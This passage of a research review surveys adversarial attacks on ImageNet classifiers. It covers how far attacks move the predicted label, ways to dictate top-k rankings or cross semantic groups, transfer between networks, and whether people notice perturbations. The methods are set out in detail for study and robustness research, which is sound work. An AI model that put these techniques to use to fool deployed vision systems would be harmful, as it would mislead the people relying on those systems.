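| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
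|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Per-image** | | | | |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Iterated sign method, least-likely loss | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Universal** | | | | |
| Iterative method | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
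| GD-UAP, which needs no images | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

DeepFool did not move the old label below third place on any of the 10,000 images. It almost always swapped the top two classes, because it stops as soon as the label flips. These small drops in rank are therefore not evidence that the classifiers resisted the attack. An attack that used the full budget on the same images could have pushed the old label much further down, as projected gradient descent did.

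Mopuri and colleagues counted a label change as severe if the Wu–Palmer similarity between the old and new labels, a measure of how close they are in meaning, was below 0.7. About 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes fall below that threshold, so a replacement picked at random would almost always count as severe. Their score was the share of severe changes among all tested images, including those on which the attack had failed. It therefore depends on both how often labels change and how far they move. An attack that changes every label, half of them severely, scores the same as one that changes half the labels, all severely.

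The two universal attacks consistently did more semantic damage than the per-image attacks. Among the per-image attacks, the one using the least-likely loss did the most semantic damage, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did the least. The fast gradient sign method did more than expected from its fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues also tested GoogLeNet on 800 photographs of dogs from 117 breeds and found that per-image attacks often changed the prediction from one breed to another.

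### Pairs that look alike but differ in meaning

DeepFool usually changes the label to a class of similar meaning, but not always. It made GoogLeNet misclassify brain coral as jackfruit, which has a similarly knobbly surface. Their Wu–Palmer similarity is 0.46, close to that of a random pair of classes, since half of all pairs score above 0.4. But jackfruit already ranked second before the attack, so the two classes are neighbours by the rank measure.

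To measure such resemblances, Mopuri and colleagues used the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one list of weights for each class, and a class scores highly when the features of the image match its list. They took the cosine between two lists as the visual similarity of the classes. For brain coral and jackfruit it is 0.23, while 95% of pairs are below 0.1. By this measure, mostly the same classes resembled each other in all four classifiers.

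Shared surroundings can have the same effect. DeepFool changed a prediction from mixing bowl to eggnog, a drink that ImageNet photographs usually show in a bowl. The two classes have a visual similarity of 0.25. Yurts and alps, with a similarity of 0.14, have similar outlines and both appear under open sky.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between classifiers. ResNet-152 had the least semantic damage of the four classifiers but the most visual damage. The visual measure uses each classifier's own templates, so part of that difference may come from the measure itself. WordNet applies the same standard to all classifiers, but it overstates how far the prediction has moved when two classes look alike but are far apart in WordNet.

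### Where transferred perturbations land

The attacks above had access to the classifier they attacked. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which classes networks predict when a perturbation made for one network also fools another. They used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of the vision transformer ViT. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven classified correctly.

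Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, run separately on each image, produced 289,244 examples that fooled a classifier other than the one used to make them. The new label was already among the fooled classifier's top five for the clean image in 71.1% of these cases, and among its top three in 59.6%. The correct class was always first, which left four other classes in the top five. A new label chosen at random would be one of those four 0.4% of the time.

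Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet's categories to check whether the new label stayed in the same group as the old one. Large groups retain more labels by chance, so the table includes the share expected if the new label were equally likely to be any of the other 999 classes. All shares are percentages.

| Group of the old label | Classes in group | Stayed in group | Expected by chance | New label in original top five |
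|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0 | 40.9 | 72.8 |
| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3 | 52.2 | 70.2 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 | 71.3 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 80.0 |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6 | 2.5 | 74.1 |
| Furnishings | 25 | 23.5 | 2.4 | 69.6 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 63.8 |

In most groups, far more new labels stay within the group than chance would predict. Mechanisms are the exception, at barely above chance. Even so, 63.8% of their new labels came from the original top five, so the perturbations moved these images to neighbouring classes too. Those neighbours are seldom other mechanisms. "Mechanism" is a category based on function, and its members need not look alike.

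Dogs also make transfer look more successful than it would on a more balanced set of classes. Canine photographs make up 13.2% of the source images but 18.4% of the successful examples. Flips from one canine class to another account for 15.6% of all successes. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many supposed successes of this kind are plausible mistakes, and that researchers should report which classes the images move to.

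Two features of the experiment favour nearby classes. Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack once it had produced an adversarial example, so they did not record how far a longer attack would have moved the prediction. The attacks also targeted a selected class on the source classifier. On another classifier, where the perturbation is less effective, it may lower the correct class's score without raising the target's, so that the runner-up becomes the top prediction. However, projected gradient descent was allowed perturbations of up to 38/255, nearly four times the usual 10/255, and 71.5% of its new labels still came from the original top five.

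### Universal perturbations and dominant labels

A universal perturbation cannot be tailored to each image's runner-up class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied how one of their iteratively computed perturbations changed GoogLeNet's predictions. They drew a graph with one point per class and an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows led to a single label, which they called dominant. This concentration arose even though the algorithm did not target particular labels.

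Mopuri and colleagues later found that such a pattern left GoogLeNet predicting only 17% of its classes across all 50,000 validation images. The iterative method builds its pattern by adding up DeepFool perturbations. In their results, DeepFool on its own causes the least semantic damage of the seven attacks, but the accumulated pattern causes much more. DeepFool's preference for nearby classes is evidently lost when one pattern has to work for every image.

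Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points. *FG-UAP* (2022), which presents a different method of making universal patterns, attributes their dominance to the pattern itself. It reports that on every classifier tested, a few classes received very large shares of the predictions, and the most common new label was always the class that the classifier assigned to the pattern alone. In effect, the classifier recognises the pattern and largely ignores the picture beneath it. Both explanations can be true, because a pattern may fall into a large region more easily than a small one.

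The old label can still have some influence on the new one. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) drew a similar graph for VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs. Some labels were again dominant, but classes of the same kind, such as cat and dog, were also strongly linked to each other.

### Patterns made by generators

NAG provides the most direct evidence of which classes a classifier predicts after a generator's perturbation is added. Mopuri and colleagues added ten of NAG's universal patterns to the 50,000 validation images and averaged the distribution of VGG-F's predicted labels. The five most common labels were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan, which have little in common. The 257 most common classes covered 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the iterative method. An even spread would need 950 classes,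 so the predictions under NAG are still heavily concentrated.

Mopuri and colleagues credit the diversity term for the wider spread, and it probably contributes, since raising its weight increased the label count for ResNet-50. But averaging over ten patterns also widens the spread. If each pattern has a few dominant labels of its own, ten patterns together will cover more labels than any one of them. The paper doesn't state whether the figure of 173 also comes from ten patterns. If it comes from a single pattern, the comparison overstates NAG's advantage.

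One of the patterns by Poursaeed and colleagues contains a bird-like shape, which fits the idea that the classifier recognises the pattern. They suggest that the generator, trained against VGG-16, produced a bird because a bird could fool the classifier on the most images. They call this an intuition and do not report how many images VGG-16 then labelled as birds. In ImageNet, 59 of the classes are birds, so a vaguely bird-like shape could raise the scores of many classes at once.

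Their targeted patterns show more clearly how much a fixed pattern can override the image. One pattern caused Inception-v3 to classify 74.1% of the validation images as "soccer ball", and another caused it to classify 61.8% as "finch". Both patterns contained shapes that resembled the target. At these rates, the new label can hardly depend on the image's content, so its distance from the old label varies from image to image. A change from "robin" to "finch" is a short move, while a change from "fire truck" to "finch" crosses the whole class hierarchy.

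### From per-image attacks to generators

Ganeshan et al. and Ozbulak et al. tested only per-image attacks, and none of the seven attacks in the 2020 comparison by Mopuri et al. was a trained generator. The NAG experiments counted labels but did not measure how far they were from the original ones. Poursaeed et al. did not report rank or semantic distances. Estimates of how far a generator moves the prediction are therefore partly inferred from other attacks.

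Of the per-image results, the old label's fall in rank probably carries over best to generators. A generator trained with reversed cross-entropy uses the same loss that pushed the old label to an average rank of 346 in the per-image tests. It also normally uses most of its perturbation budget and, unlike DeepFool, isn't designed to stop as soon as the label changes. But its perturbation is less well fitted to each image, so the old label may not fall as far.

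The new label is harder to predict from per-image results. Image-dependent generators have tended to settle on simple or nearly identical patterns, though they could in principle learn to send each picture to a neighbouring class. Generators with such similar patterns behave much like a universal perturbation, so the new labels are likely to cluster around a few dominant ones. The finding that 71% of transferred examples stay in the original top five is therefore a poor guide to what a generator would do, especially since the attacks behind it stopped early.

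The classifiers in these experiments are also old, the newest being the two vision transformers that Ozbulak and colleagues tested in 2021. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) proposed a benchmark that reports the average hierarchical distance of mistakes under attack alongside accuracy, but a brief search turned up no such measurements on classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

Shi and colleagues measured the ancestor distance of ordinary mistakes on unperturbed photographs for 75 models, including 39 that had learned from images paired with text. Models whose mistakes on ImageNet were semantically closer to the correct class tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches. This held even where ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor, so models with similar accuracy can differ in how far their mistakes are from the correct class. It is unknown whether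 the same differences appear under attack, because an ordinary mistake usually arises from an ambiguous picture, while a perturbation can move the prediction for a clear picture towards a class it does not resemble.

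## Can the distance between old and new class be controlled?

An attacker can control the distance by building it into the loss, though most attacks are designed only to change the label. On the attacked classifier, researchers have kept the old label in second place or pushed it hundreds of places down the ranking, and have filled the first ten places with labels of their choice. Controlling more of the ranking usually takes a larger perturbation, and much of the control is lost when the perturbation is applied to other classifiers.

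### Changing first place and keeping the rest

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators to put a chosen class first and leave the other classes in their original order. For an image x, a generator's output x̂ and a target class t, the loss is

β · ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + ‖f(x̂) − r(f(x), t)‖₂,

where f gives the classifier's probabilities. The first term keeps the picture close to the original, with β as its weight. The second compares the new probabilities with a desired list r. To make this list, the reranking function r takes the clean image's probabilities, replaces the target's with α times the highest one, and rescales everything to add up to 1. Baluja and Fischer set α to 1.5.

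In the five-class example, with fire truck as the target, the desired scores are 56.5% for fire truck, 37.7% for tabby cat, 5.1% for tiger cat, 0.7% for lynx and 0.03% for sofa. Fire truck moves from last place to first, and tabby cat, the original label, drops only to second.

The loss mainly penalizes changes in order among the most probable classes. If the classifier swapped lynx and sofa in the desired list, the second term would be only 0.009, compared with 0.75 for the unperturbed image. Keeping improbable classes in order therefore reduces the loss very little.

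Baluja and Fischer measured the order on MNIST, with one generator for each target digit. These are the results for one of their three architectures:

| Weight β on similarity | Target ranked first | Old label second, when target is first | Average shift of the other nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 66.6% | 95.5% | 0.85 places |
| 0.005 | 82.5% | 96.6% | 0.90 places |
| 0.001 | 91.4% | 97.5% | 0.97 places |

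A random reordering of nine digits would shift each by about three places on average, so the generators kept much of the order. Lowering β raised the success rate but made the digits look less like the originals. When the generator also received the classifier's hidden activations as input, the old label ranked second slightly more often, at 97.6% instead of 95.5% for the highest β.

Baluja and Fischer used the same method on ImageNet to attack Inception-ResNet-v2 with four target classes. Generators that redrew the whole image succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of images, depending on the target and the architecture. Generators that only added a perturbation succeeded on up to 85.6%, but almost never produced the label "volcano". These generators added nearly the same pattern to every image, along the edges or in the corners, where Baluja and Fischer presume it disturbs the other top classes less.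 They report no measurements of the class order on ImageNet, so it is unclear how well the method preserves a ranking of 1,000 classes.

### Pushing the old label out of the first k places

Image-recognition services often return several suggestions, so the right answer may still be on the list after a successful attack. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) extends DeepFool to remove the old label from the whole list. The extended method, kFool, uses the k nearest boundaries between labels instead of only the nearest one. It scales the direction towards each boundary to length 1, adds the directions together, and steps along the sum. It repeats this until the old label is no longer in the top k.

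The length of the perturbation needed depends on the angle between these directions. Suppose two boundaries are flat and equally far away, at distance d. If they lie in the same direction, a perturbation of length d reaches both. At right angles, the shortest perturbation that reaches both has length 1.4d, and at 150° it has length 3.9d. Similar classes probably lie in similar directions, so passing a second breed of cat may add little length.

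kFool moves the old label about as far as requested and then stops. On MNIST with k = 3, it pushed the label out of the top three for 99.9% of images but out of the top five for only 9.4%. With k = 5, it pushed the label out of the top five for 99.8%. On ImageNet with k = 5, the perturbations for ResNet-18 averaged 0.61% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 0.24% for DeepFool, which only has to change the label.

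That factor of 2.5 compares two fast approximations, so it may not be the true minimum increase in perturbation size. In another comparison by Tursynbek and colleagues, a top-five version of the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations with half the L2 size of kFool's, but took 33.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.68 for kFool.

They also put kFool in place of DeepFool in the iterative method for universal perturbations, with k = 3 and an L∞ budget of 10. The table shows the share of test images in per cent:

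| Attacked classifier | Label changed: ordinary pattern | Label changed: top-three pattern | Old label out of top three: ordinary pattern | Old label out of top three: top-three pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| VGG-16 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 73.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 85.5 |

The ordinary universal perturbation already removes the old label from the top three on most images, and optimising for that aim raises the share of such images by only one to five points. When a universal perturbation changes the predicted class, it usually moves the old label well down the ranking.

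An attacker without access to the weights can achieve the same aim by querying the classifier for its scores. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, add small random patterns to the image and record how each one changes the gap between the old label and the class it has to fall behind. A weighted sum of the patterns estimates the gradient. The attack follows this estimate until the old label leaves the top K, then searches along the boundary for a smaller perturbation that still works. The table gives success rates in per cent on ResNet-50, with the L2 limit measured for pixel values from 0 to 1:

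| Places to clear (K) | L2 limit 1, 30,000 queries | L2 limit 2, 30,000 queries | L2 limit 2, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 99.3 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 93.9 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 92.6 | 12.4 |

Clearing four places instead of one lowers the attack's success rate by 27 points under the tighter perturbation limit but only 7 under the looser one. With few queries, the drop is large even under the looser limit. An attacker can compensate for the harder goal with a larger perturbation or more queries.

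### Dictating the first k labels

Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, began by measuring where attacks leave the old label. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with randomly chosen target labels and compared it with three untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Old label still in top five | Average rank of old label |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 1,000 steps per trial | 87.0% | 2.6 |
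| Carlini–Wagner, up to 30 steps per trial | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| Iterated sign method with momentum | 1.9% | 404.4 |

The longer Carlini–Wagner search finds smaller perturbations, which leave the old label closer to the top, so the label's average rank of 2.6 reflects a more thorough attack, not a weaker one. The attack's loss drops to zero once the target leads, and any further change would only enlarge the perturbation. The new label can still be far from the old one because the target was chosen at random.

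To control more of the ranking, Zhang and Wu specify the top k labels and their order. Their first method adds up Carlini–Wagner penalties for each position held by the wrong class. Their second, adversarial distillation, specifies a full probability distribution and trains the perturbation to make the classifier reproduce it. To build this distribution, they give the first target a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. Every other class, including the old label, gets a logit between about −1 and 1, with higher values for classes whose names are closer in meaning to those of the targets.

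With five targets and all other logits at 0, the desired probabilities are 32.9%, 24.3%, 18.0%, 13.4% and 9.9%, leaving 1.5% for the remaining 995 classes. The old label is one of those 995, so this loss also pushes it down, whereas Baluja and Fischer's reranking function keeps it in second place.

These are the results for random targets on ResNet-50 with the longer search. L2 sizes are averages for pixel values from 0 to 1.

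| Labels dictated | Carlini–Wagner: success | Carlini–Wagner: L2 size | Distillation: success | Distillation: L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

With distillation, dictating five labels takes a perturbation about three times as large in L2 norm as dictating one, and dictating ten takes one about seven times as large. The largest change to any pixel value rises from about 6 grey levels for one label to 11 for five and 21 for ten. With only 30 steps per trial, the success rate for ten labels falls to 0.2%. At 20 labels or more, both methods mostly fail even with the longer search.

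Controlling more labels is also harder when the attacker sees only the scores. Reza and colleagues put a chosen set of labels into the top K places, in any order. With an L2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries, they succeeded on 98.6% of images for one label, 92.0% for two, 78.8% for three and 63.4% for four. They took each set from the top predictions for another photograph, and labels that already occur together are probably easier to produce than a random set.

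### Disrupting the features

The Feature Disruptive Attack by Ganeshan and colleagues does not specify a ranking. It goes through the classifier's layers and sorts the activations on the clean image into two groups. Activations above the average across channels at their position count as support for the current prediction, and the rest do not. The attack then lowers the first group and raises the second. For each layer it minimises

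log ‖supporting activations‖₂ − log ‖other activations‖₂,

and it adds up the results for all the layers it uses. A high activation doesn't always support the prediction, as Ganeshan and colleagues concede, but the approximation works well enough in practice. Unlike the feature-level generators tested for transfer, the attack uses many layers at once and fixes the direction in which each activation should move.

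The next table averages results over the five normally trained classifiers in the comparison. All four attacks took five steps within an L∞ budget of 4.

| Attack | Fooling rate | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 97.1% | 27 | 46 |
| Reversed cross-entropy | 97.1% | 68 | 346 |
| Least likely | 85.3% | 473 | 117 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 98.8% | 472 | 501 |

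The feature attack moves both labels far without a larger budget. Both ranks are close to 501, the average for a random ranking, so the attack seems to erase the original ranking without favouring any particular class.

The caption test supports this interpretation. The feature attack lowered the captioning program's CIDEr score to 4.9, which is about a tenth of the score under the score-based attacks and close to the score for white noise.

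Adversarial training reduces the effect. On the classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing, at a budget of 8, the feature attack gave a rank of 119 for the new label before the attack and 82 for the old label after it. The margin loss gave 11 for both, but it fooled the classifier on 87.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for the feature attack.

### Moving to another group of classes

A large change in rank can still produce a label with a similar meaning. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, divided ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups based on WordNet, such as dogs (130 labels), birds (59), vehicles (68) and devices (172). Their attack, FilterFool, counts as a semantic success only if the new label belongs to a different group. Its adversarial loss is

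(sum of the positive logits in the old label's group) − (highest logit outside the group).

In the five-class example, tabby cat, tiger cat and lynx all belong to "other mammals", so the loss on the clean image is (8 + 6 + 4) − 1 = 17. Moving against the gradient lowers the scores of all three cats and raises the score of sofa, the highest-scoring class outside the group. The margin loss would have raised the score of tiger cat instead.

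FilterFool trains a small convolutional network to imitate an ordinary photo filter, such as brightening or detail enhancement, while fooling the classifier. It sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. Training runs for up to 3,000 steps and stops once the altered image fools the classifier and resembles the filtered one, which suggests that each image needs its own run.

For the filter settings in the main comparison, the new label was outside the old group on at least 99.9% of images when tested on the classifier used in training. DeepFool, averaged over the same three classifiers, changed the label on 98.0% of images but moved it outside the old group on only 38.5%. An iterated sign attack using the least-likely loss moved the label outside the old group on 97.2%. An attack can therefore reach another group without the grouped loss, but the grouped loss lets the attacker use whichever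 outside class is easiest to reach.

Another way to control semantic distance is to choose the target label by its meaning. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) turned each class name into a list of numbers using pretrained models. BERT and TinyLLAMA process text, while CLIP learned from images with captions. For each class, they chose the most similar and least similar other classes as targets. They also chose targets using Wu–Palmer similarity in WordNet, which gives many distant classes the same value. Language models make finer distinctions, and researchers don't have to match each class to WordNet by hand. But a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine.

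On average across five attacks and three classifiers, the nearest target became the new label on 46% to 56% of images, depending on the source of similarity, and the farthest target on 39% to 44%. The fooling rate was close to 80% in both cases, so many images received a label the attacker had not chosen. With CLIP's farthest targets, 77.5% of images changed label but only 39.2% changed to the target. The near targets from WordNet and CLIP were the easiest to reach, and the distant targets from CLIP and TinyLLAMA were the hardest. Results varied widely between attacks and classifiers, so these averages are a rough guide at best.

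### One perturbation, many chosen labels

In *Multi-attacks* (2023), Stanislav Fort optimised a single perturbation that, when added to each image in a set, moves it to a class chosen for that image. This worked for up to hundreds of images at once. He also made perturbations that produce different labels at different strengths.

These results help explain why so many kinds of control are possible. A perturbation has 150,528 adjustable numbers, far more than there are images in such a set. In a linear approximation, one perturbation can meet many conditions if their pixel gradients differ enough. But each condition adds to the perturbation's size. If the changes needed for different images are equally large and at right angles to one another, the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of images, so 100 images need a perturbation ten times as large as one image.

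A multi-attack is also fitted to a known set of images. A universal perturbation has to work on images that weren't used to make it, and those images tend to end up with a few dominant labels. Fort's result therefore doesn't mean that a generator could send every new photograph to a separately chosen class.

### What extra distance costs

Zhang and Wu provide the most direct measurement of the cost in perturbation size. They dictated the top five labels on ResNet-50 and chose the targets in different ways. All attacks in the table succeeded on every image, so the L2 sizes are comparable:

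| Five target labels | Distillation: L2 size | Carlini–Wagner: L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on the clean image | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Most similar in meaning to the old label | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Random | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| Least similar in meaning | 1.39 | 2.15 |
| Lowest scores on the clean image | 1.47 | 2.25 |

The target class's score rank affects perturbation size more than its similarity in meaning does. Moving from the highest-scoring targets to the lowest-scoring ones multiplies the size by 2.3 with distillation, while moving from the most similar to the least similar multiplies it by 1.3. The increase levels off at lower ranks, since random targets need perturbations about twice the size of those for the highest-scoring targets, but the lowest-scoring targets need only 9% more than random ones. Most ImageNet classes are unrelated to any given picture, so a random class is already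 nearly as hard to reach as the lowest-scoring one.

With less computation, attacks also succeed less often when the new class is further from the old one. When the search was limited to 30 steps per trial, distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images with the highest-scoring targets and 68.6% with the lowest-scoring ones. For the Carlini–Wagner version, the rates were 93.0% and 13.4%.

These figures apply to attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget can sometimes move the labels further without a larger perturbation, as the Feature Disruptive Attack did, because a smaller move would not have used the budget's full effect. Trained generators also tend to use most of their budget, so pushing the old label far down should require little extra perturbation, while reaching a particular distant class is likely to still require a large one.

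Control over the new label transfers poorly to other classifiers. One of Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generators made the chosen digit the top prediction on 82.5% of images for the classifier it was trained against, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% for four others, including one with the same architecture. Training against three classifiers raised the rates on two classifiers not used in training to 37.9% and 70.2%. The universal top-three patterns removed the old label from the top three on 67% to 86% of images for the classifiers they were made for, and on 15% to 42% for other classifiers.

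The semantic results show how distance changes when a perturbation transfers. This table averages them over the six pairs of different source and attacked classifiers among ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet. EdgeFool, an earlier method by Shamsabadi and colleagues, also enhances detail but uses the ordinary margin loss.

| Attack | Label changed | Label left its group | Share of changed labels that left their group |
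|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 3.5% | 1.5% | 42% |
| Iterated sign method | 6.7% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Iterated sign method, least-likely loss | 12.8% | 8.9% | 69% |
| EdgeFool | 37.7% | 18.2% | 48% |
| FilterFool, detail enhancement | 42.0% | 22.2% | 53% |

On the classifier it was trained against, FilterFool moved every image to another group. On other classifiers, barely half of the labels it changed moved to another group, only slightly more than with EdgeFool. The least-likely loss retained more of the distance between old and new class, but changed far fewer labels. Part of FilterFool's transfer probably comes from the filter itself, since ordinary detail enhancement alone misled ResNet-50 on 29% of images. An attacker who can't access the classifier can therefore change some labels, but has much less control over what the new labels are.

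## Do people see the change?

Most attacks limit visibility indirectly, by capping how much pixel values may change. Anyone can check this cap by subtracting the original image from the altered one, but whether people notice the change also depends on the picture, the pattern and how they look at it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used a pixel norm in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and half used it because earlier papers had.

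### Three claims about visibility

Someone who calls a perturbed image "visually unchanged" may be making any of three claims:

- The numerical change is small.
- A person who compares the two images cannot tell them apart.
- A person who sees only the perturbed image does not suspect that anyone has altered it.

Even when the numerical change is small, people may be able to tell the altered image from the original, or may find it suspicious on its own. A faint grid of dots across a clear sky may stay within a tight limit on pixel changes and still look odd to someone who has never seen the original. An altered image can also look ordinary even though people can tell it from the original. If an attacker darkens a photograph of a robin by 10 grey levels, a careful viewer with both versions may notice, but the darker one on its own looks like any other photograph.

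The relevant test depends on whether the viewer has the original image. A moderator checking uploaded photographs usually has nothing to compare them with, but a photographer who finds a copy of her own picture online can check it against the original. Studies of either situation need unaltered images as a control, because people sometimes report a difference between identical pictures or suspect that an unaltered picture has been changed.

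### What the distance measures compute

The L∞ and L2 norms are both p-norms, which raise each absolute change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The higher p is, the more the largest changes count. No p-norm depends on where in the picture the changes are or what surrounds them.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image, it multiplies three factors:

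SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) · (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) · (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃).

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ its standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. The factors compare brightness, contrast and the arrangement of light and dark, and identical windows score 1. The small constants C keep the fractions stable when a window is almost uniform.

Perturbations with equal norms can differ in visibility. In a made-up example, one grey window of 8 × 8 pixels shows clear sky, with an average value of 180 and a standard deviation of 2. Another shows grass, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. The attacker either adds a checkerboard to a window, raising half its values by 10 and lowering the other half by 10, or brightens the whole sky window by 10. The SSIM values use the usual constants and assume that the checkerboard is unrelated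 to the detail already in the window.

| Window | Change | L∞ | L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | checkerboard of ±10 | 10 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Grass | checkerboard of ±10 | 10 | 80 | 0.97 |
| Sky | every value raised by 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.999 |

The checkerboard is the only pattern in the sky, but in the grass much stronger variations hide it, an effect vision scientists call masking. Brightening the sky evenly adds no pattern. Both norms are the same for all three changes, while their SSIM scores differ in the order one would expect from a human viewer.

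LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through a fixed classifier and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel activations to length 1.
3. Divide the results by √(w · h), where w and h are the layer's width and height.
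4. Join the numbers from all layers into one long list φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance d(x, x̂) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂.

The original LPIPS also multiplies the activations by weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because LPIPS matches human vision well without them.

Suppose one layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If the perturbation doubles both activations, the scaled values stay the same and the LPIPS distance is zero. If it swaps them, the scaled values become 0.8 and 0.6. A swap at every position gives a distance of 0.28, but a swap at one position in a hundred gives only 0.028, because LPIPS averages over the picture. A small but obvious blot can therefore produce a low LPIPS distance.

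LPIPS can also overstate the visible change. Feature-level generators such as Nakka and Salzmann's learn to push a classifier's internal activations as far as possible from their original values. If LPIPS uses the same classifier, or a closely related one, the distance it computes may be large even when people see little change.

### When does a change become noticeable?

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a perturbation must be for people to just notice it. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. In each trial, they started from the unperturbed photograph, used arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the perturbation, and submitted the image once the difference was just noticeable.

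Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two came from gradient attacks on the classifier Inception-v3. The other eight each shifted a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, which allowed a test of all p-norms at once. If s values each change by a grey levels, the p-norm is a · s^(1/p), so two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same norm for every p. If some p-norm matched human perception, people would notice both perturbations at the same value of a.

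Participants did not see the change. On the cat, they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values only once it reached a median of 62 grey levels, but they noticed it at 37 when the red values were around the eyes. On the panda, they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but at 31 when the 288 values were all three colours of 96 scattered pixels. People evidently look at eyes, and they notice a change more readily when all three colours change together.

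Changing more of the picture did not always make the change easier to notice. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change noticeable.

The two gradient attacks were much easier to notice than a smooth change of the same size that moved every value towards mid-grey, which mainly lowers the contrast. On the panda, the fast gradient sign method became noticeable when its absolute changes added up to a median of 1,068,581, or about 4.0 grey levels for each of the 268,203 values. People noticed this noise-like pattern at less than half the strength of the contrast change. On the macaw, projected gradient descent became noticeable at a median L2 norm of 1,049, compared with 4,402 for the contrast change. These are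 root-mean-square changes of about 2.0 and 8.5 grey levels per value.

Sen and colleagues also tried SSIM, the distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one image's histogram would have to shift to match the other's. A perfect measure would give all just-noticeable versions of a photograph the same value, and none did. The pixel 3-norm came closest, with the least variation after each measure's values were divided by the photograph's distance from a black image. Its values still varied considerably, and the ranking may depend on this scaling. The comparison also used only three photographs.

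Distance between network features matched human perception worst. At the just-noticeable point on the macaw, the median L2 distance between features was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. The attack was designed to disturb Inception-v3, so it changed that network's features a lot before people saw anything. This is not direct evidence against LPIPS, because Sen and colleagues did not test it and it uses many layers, often of a network other than the attacked one.

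### Comparing two images

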